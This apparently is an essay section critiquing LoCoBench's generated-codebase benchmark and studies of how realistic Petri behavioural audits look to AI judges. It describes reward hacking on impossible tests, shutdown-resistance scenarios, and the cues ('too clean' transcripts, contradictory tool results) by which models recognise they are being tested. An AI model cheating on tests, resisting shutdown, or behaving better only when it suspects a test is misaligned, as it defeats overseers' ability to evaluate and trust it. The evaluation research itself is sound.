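A generator can also supply the whole project in which a model has to work. Evaluators can generate a thousand projects in any language and set the size and architecture of each. They don't need a company's permission to publish the code, and they avoid most questions about open-source licences. The tested models also can't have seen a new project in training, whereas OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes in SWE-bench Verified, which uses public repositories.

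That last advantage fades once the projects are public, because later models may train on them. It is also incomplete from the start, because a model that shares the generator's habits may find a project's code easier to predict even without having trained on it.

### How LoCoBench builds its projects

A large example is the benchmark that Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) of Salesforce AI Research present in *LoCoBench*. It tests how well models handle large amounts of code at once, with 8,000 scenarios set in 1,000 generated projects. The pipeline has five phases:

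1. *Specifications:* The pipeline combines ten programming languages, 36 domains, ten architectures, eight themes and four levels of complexity into 1,000 project descriptions, 100 per language. Each lists the required features and a target size. One describes "CanvasQuest GraphQL Studio", a small Java service for storyboards with 12 files and about 26,600 tokens.
2. *Code:* For each description, the pipeline lays out the project, defines the interfaces between its modules, and generates the files in order of dependency. The result is about 50,000 files with 15 million lines.
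3. *Scenarios:* Every project becomes the setting for eight tasks, such as investigating a bug, adding a feature or restructuring code across files. An algorithm picks the relevant files, and a language model writes the task and the reference answer.
4. *Validation:* Compilers, style checkers and other automatic tools screen the results. No language model takes part in this phase.
5. *Scoring:* The tested models answer, and 17 metrics combine into a score from 0 to 5.

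The bug tasks may require a model to find faults that aren't in the code. In one task, security scans fail because a service has silently dropped log entries since a recent deployment. The project has no deployment history, and the paper describes no step that plants a bug in the code. The scenario writer is told to produce only a description, instructions and a reference answer. A real fault would probably have to be one that the generator made by accident and the scenario writer noticed.

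Qiu and colleagues don't name the model or models that wrote the projects, so readers can't exclude the generator from the ranking or check whether models from the same family have an advantage.

### What the artefact filter checks

The validation phase includes a filter for signs of machine generation: overly regular names, artificially systematic file organisation, near-copies of code, and idioms that don't suit the language. Qiu and colleagues don't report the filter's thresholds or how many scenarios it removed. A filter like this can catch only the patterns its designers thought of, and the classifiers described earlier can tell generated code from human code by much subtler patterns.

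Other checks push the projects towards tidiness. Qiu and colleagues report that 98.7% of the code compiles and that 94% passes a check for following its intended architecture. They put documentation coverage at 85% and estimate that it is 60 to 70% in industry. They treat these figures as signs of quality, but the gap in documentation is also a measure of how the projects differ from real software. The fifteen-year-old repository described at the start would do badly on most of these checks.

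Code can also compile without doing what its documentation describes. One Python example in the paper is an event system that, according to its docstring, supports both synchronous and asynchronous handlers. The function shown would fail with an ordinary synchronous handler that returns nothing, because it passes every handler's result to a call that accepts only asynchronous results.

Qiu and colleagues don't compare the projects with real repositories. They argue that the distribution of project sizes mirrors that of real software because it has many small projects and a few large ones, but they give no figures for real software.

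### What the LoCoBench score measures

The 13 tested models scored between 2.07 and 2.31 out of 5. The score is a weighted sum of four components, so the most that a component can separate two models is five times its weight times its range:

| Component | Weight | Range across models | Largest effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (such as design and robustness) | 40% | 0.339–0.379 | 0.08 |
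| Functional correctness (compiling and tests) | 30% | 0.347–0.385 | 0.06 |
| Code quality (security and style) | 20% | 0.678–0.773 | 0.10 |
| Use of long context | 10% | 0.343–0.565 | 0.11 |

Functional correctness distinguishes the models least, even though it has the second-largest weight. One of its four metrics, performance on unit tests, is 0.199 or 0.200 for every model from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Scores this similar seem more likely to be a default value than real measurements.

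*Spearman's rank correlation* shows how little the overall ranking has to do with working code. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s ranks in two lists of $n$ models, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

A rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The rank correlation between the overall score and its functional component is about −0.24. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and eleventh on functional correctness, while OpenAI's o3 came tenth overall and first on functional correctness.

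The published results are also inconsistent. Each model's four component scores are nearly identical in all eight task categories, yet its total score varies between categories, which is impossible under the scoring formula. In an appendix, GPT-4o scores highest of four models, with 3.92 on easy scenarios and 2.18 on expert ones, but in the main results it comes last of 13, with 2.04 and 2.08.

Difficulty has almost no effect in the main results. Ten of the 13 models scored slightly higher on expert scenarios than on easy ones, although Qiu and colleagues describe a clear decline. The difficulty labels may partly explain this. Expert scenarios should have contexts of 500,000 to a million tokens, but the three printed in the paper list lengths of 82,348, 383,018 and 484,726.

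### Agents in the same projects

*LoCoBench-Agent* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, turned the 8,000 scenarios into interactive sessions in which an agent searches, reads and edits files. Six models had comprehension scores between 0.71 and 0.75 at every difficulty level, and several did better in the largest projects than in the smallest. The researchers suggest that the largest projects have more explicit documentation and clearer boundaries between modules. If so, these codebases become easier to navigate as they grow, while real ones often become harder because they grow through years of patches by different people.

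The scores may also be flat because they barely depend on understanding the project. One of the five comprehension metrics multiplies the share of available tools the agent used by the share of its tool calls that succeeded. Others check whether imports resolve and whether names follow the existing style. None of the benchmark's nine metrics directly measures whether the agent completed the task.

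All the models scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on consistency across files, which Qiu and colleagues take as a sign that this ability is mature. But matching a project's style is easy if one generator wrote all of it in one style. It is harder if half the modules use camelCase and half use snake_case, because the agent has to work out which convention applies.

A table in *LoCoBench-Agent* nevertheless lists the benchmark as using authentic repositories, and Salesforce promotes it as evidence of how AI tools will handle "massive enterprise codebases". Neither paper offers data on real codebases to support this.

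### Would real codebases rank the models differently?

Tests on generated projects could still rank models correctly even if the projects were unrealistic. If the projects raised every model's score by the same amount, the scores would be too high but the order would be right. The order can be wrong if some models gain more than others, for example because they share the generator's habits or depend more on good documentation.

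The LoCoBench papers don't test this, and the other evidence is indirect. The correlation Yuan and colleagues found between scores on generated and human-written benchmarks was for mathematics and language understanding, not code. Qiu and colleagues cite LongCodeBench, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 29% to 3% as the context grew. LoCoBench scores showed no similar drop, but the two benchmarks also differ in their models, tasks and scoring, so the contrast is weak evidence about the effect of generated code itself.

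A fair test would pair each generated project with a real repository of the same language, size and purpose. Evaluators would then set the same kinds of task in both and grade them with equally thorough tests. They would also have to allow for noise. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two benchmarks, meaning the correlation of each with a repeat of itself, then the expected correlation between them is

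$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}.$$

If two benchmarks each have a reliability of 0.8, their scores will correlate at only about 0.8 even if they measure exactly the same ability. A lower correlation could point to a difference between generated and real codebases.

Evaluators can also gain some control without generating the code. Fu, Guan and colleagues (2025) built CorePipe, which automatically turns existing repositories into test cases, partly because earlier benchmarks gave evaluators little control over where in a repository the questions fall. The code is still written by humans, but the tested models may have seen it in training.

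### Audits that look like tests

An unrealistic project may produce a misleading score in a test of ability. In a *behavioural audit*, which tests whether a model misbehaves when it has the chance, an unrealistic project could also reveal to the model that it is being tested. The model might then behave better than it would with real users.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) studies this problem with Petri, an automated auditing tool. In Petri, an auditor model plays the user and simulates the environment, including the files and command results, while a target model works on the task. By default, the auditor has to invent the codebase, the tool definitions and the target's system prompt.

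To measure realism, the researchers compared the transcript of each audit with transcripts of real use. They showed a judge model one of each, told it that one came from a test, and asked it to rank them by realism. For an audit transcript $e$ and real transcripts $d_1, \ldots, d_N$, the *realism win rate* is

$$W(e) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{the judge ranks } e \text{ as more realistic than } d_i],$$

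where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. A judge that couldn't tell audits from real use would give a win rate of about 50%.

The main experiment used five scenarios about *reward hacking*, which here means getting a test to pass by cheating instead of fixing the code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was auditor, target and judge. The user asks the target to repair a bug without changing the tests, but one test is impossible to satisfy. The researchers ran ten audits per scenario and compared each with 25 sessions from the first author's use of Claude Code.

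The average win rate was 4.6% with invented environments and 32.8% when the auditor could draw on real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Even then, the judge picked out the audit in about two thirds of the pairs. Real prompts and tools without codebases also raised the win rate substantially, so the codebases account for only part of the gain. Less relevant codebases worked almost as well as closely matching ones, although the auditor was more likely to ignore them and invent its own.

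Kissane and colleagues also examined the reasons that the judge gave when it correctly identified audits from one such scenario. They counted four telltale signs:

- The transcript was "too clean".
- The user behaved unrealistically.
- The situation put artificial pressure on the target.
- The results of tool calls contradicted each other.

Real resources made the first three signs less common, with a large drop in "too clean". Contradictory results became slightly more common, probably because a real codebase is more complicated and harder for the auditor to simulate consistently. Running the code instead of simulating it should remove this sign. The judge's stated reasons may not be its actual ones, but citing excessive tidiness is consistent with the comparisons of human and generated code.

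### When the task gives the test away

A realistic codebase doesn't help much if the task is implausible. In another scenario, the target, Claude Sonnet 4, learns that a new version is about to replace it and has access to the script that will shut it down. The win rate was near 0% even with real resources. Making the scenario more detailed and plausible raised the rate to 15.0% without real resources, and adding them raised it only to 19.3%.

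Bayes' rule explains why. Let $o$ be the odds that a task of this kind is a test, before the model has seen any code. If the code is $L$ times as likely to appear in a test as in real use, the odds become $oL$, assuming that the code is independent evidence. A perfectly realistic codebase has $L = 1$ and leaves the odds unchanged. Suppose that 10% of ordinary bug fixes and 99% of shutdown scenarios are tests, and that an invented codebase has $L = 20$:

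| Chance that it is a test | Invented codebase | Realistic codebase |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug fix | 69% | 10% |
| Threatened shutdown | 99.9% | 99% |

Realistic code removes the suspicion that artificial code creates, but the task itself can still look like a test. When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with each other, the judge tended to think that conversations containing harmful requests were tests. Real resources consistently improved the win rate on three ordinary programming tasks, which gave no reason for suspicion.

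### The order of the transcripts

Menon later showed that the win rate depends on how the judge sees the transcripts. The experiment compared ten Petri transcripts, about resisting shutdown and tampering with monitoring, with ten real chatbot conversations about technical tasks. The judges saw every pair in both orders, and also rated each transcript separately from 0 to 10:

| Judge | Gain from appearing second | Win rate, averaged over both orders | Win rate implied by separate ratings |
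|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30–43 points | 28–45% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7–9 points | 4.4–7% | 0% |

The judges favoured whichever transcript came second, and Sonnet 4.5, the judge in the original study, did so strongly. Averaging over both orders removes that advantage, but with Sonnet as judge, the win rates were still 28 to 45 points higher than its separate ratings of each transcript implied. In those ratings, no audit transcript scored higher on average than any real one.

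The win rate can still be useful when a judge prefers the second transcript. Suppose the judge recognises the audit in some pairs and picks the second transcript in the remaining share $u$. If the audit comes second in half of those remaining pairs, its win rate is $u/2$, the same as if the judge had guessed at random when unsure. The win rate therefore still rises as audits become harder to recognise. With a fixed order, it would be 0 if the audit always came first and $u$ if it always came second.

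Order could explain the rise from 4.6% to 32.8% only if the audits with real resources came second more often than the others. Otherwise, the rise suggests that the judge became less certain. Kissane and colleagues' other two measures also improved, and order can't have affected them because they don't involve pairs. The judge gave the audits higher realism ratings when it rated them alone, and the target wrote less often that it might be in a test. Sonnet 4.5 graded both measures, so they aren't fully independent.

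The improvement is therefore more reliable than the 32.8% figure itself, which doesn't mean that a third of the audits would pass as real, because a stronger judge might recognise many more of them. In a small pilot with transcripts made from real resources, Menon found that Opus 4.5 never mistook an audit for the real conversation in 50 comparisons, even when the audit was in the favoured second position. However, those audits used the shutdown and monitoring scenarios, where the task alone may have revealed that they were audits.

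Separate ratings better match the situation of a target model, which is given only its own conversation. But they can also be wrong, and Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real Claude Code sessions as tests. Evaluators would do best to report both separate ratings and pairwise comparisons, and to show every pair in both orders.

### Does realism change behaviour?

More realistic audits didn't significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the impossible tests. The rate rose slightly for Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for reward hacking, but the error bars were wide. The simplest explanation is that recognising a test has little effect on this kind of cheating. Another is that the audits were still too easy to recognise. Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is in a test.

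The judge's success also doesn't show that the target recognised the test. The judge was told that one of two transcripts was a test and had to pick it out, while the target was fixing a bug and had no such hint. To measure directly how generated code affects behaviour, researchers could give a model the same impossible test in a real repository and in a generated copy of it, with real command output in both. If the model cheated less in the copy, and the reduction came mostly from sessions where it mentioned being tested, the artificial code would be a likely cause.
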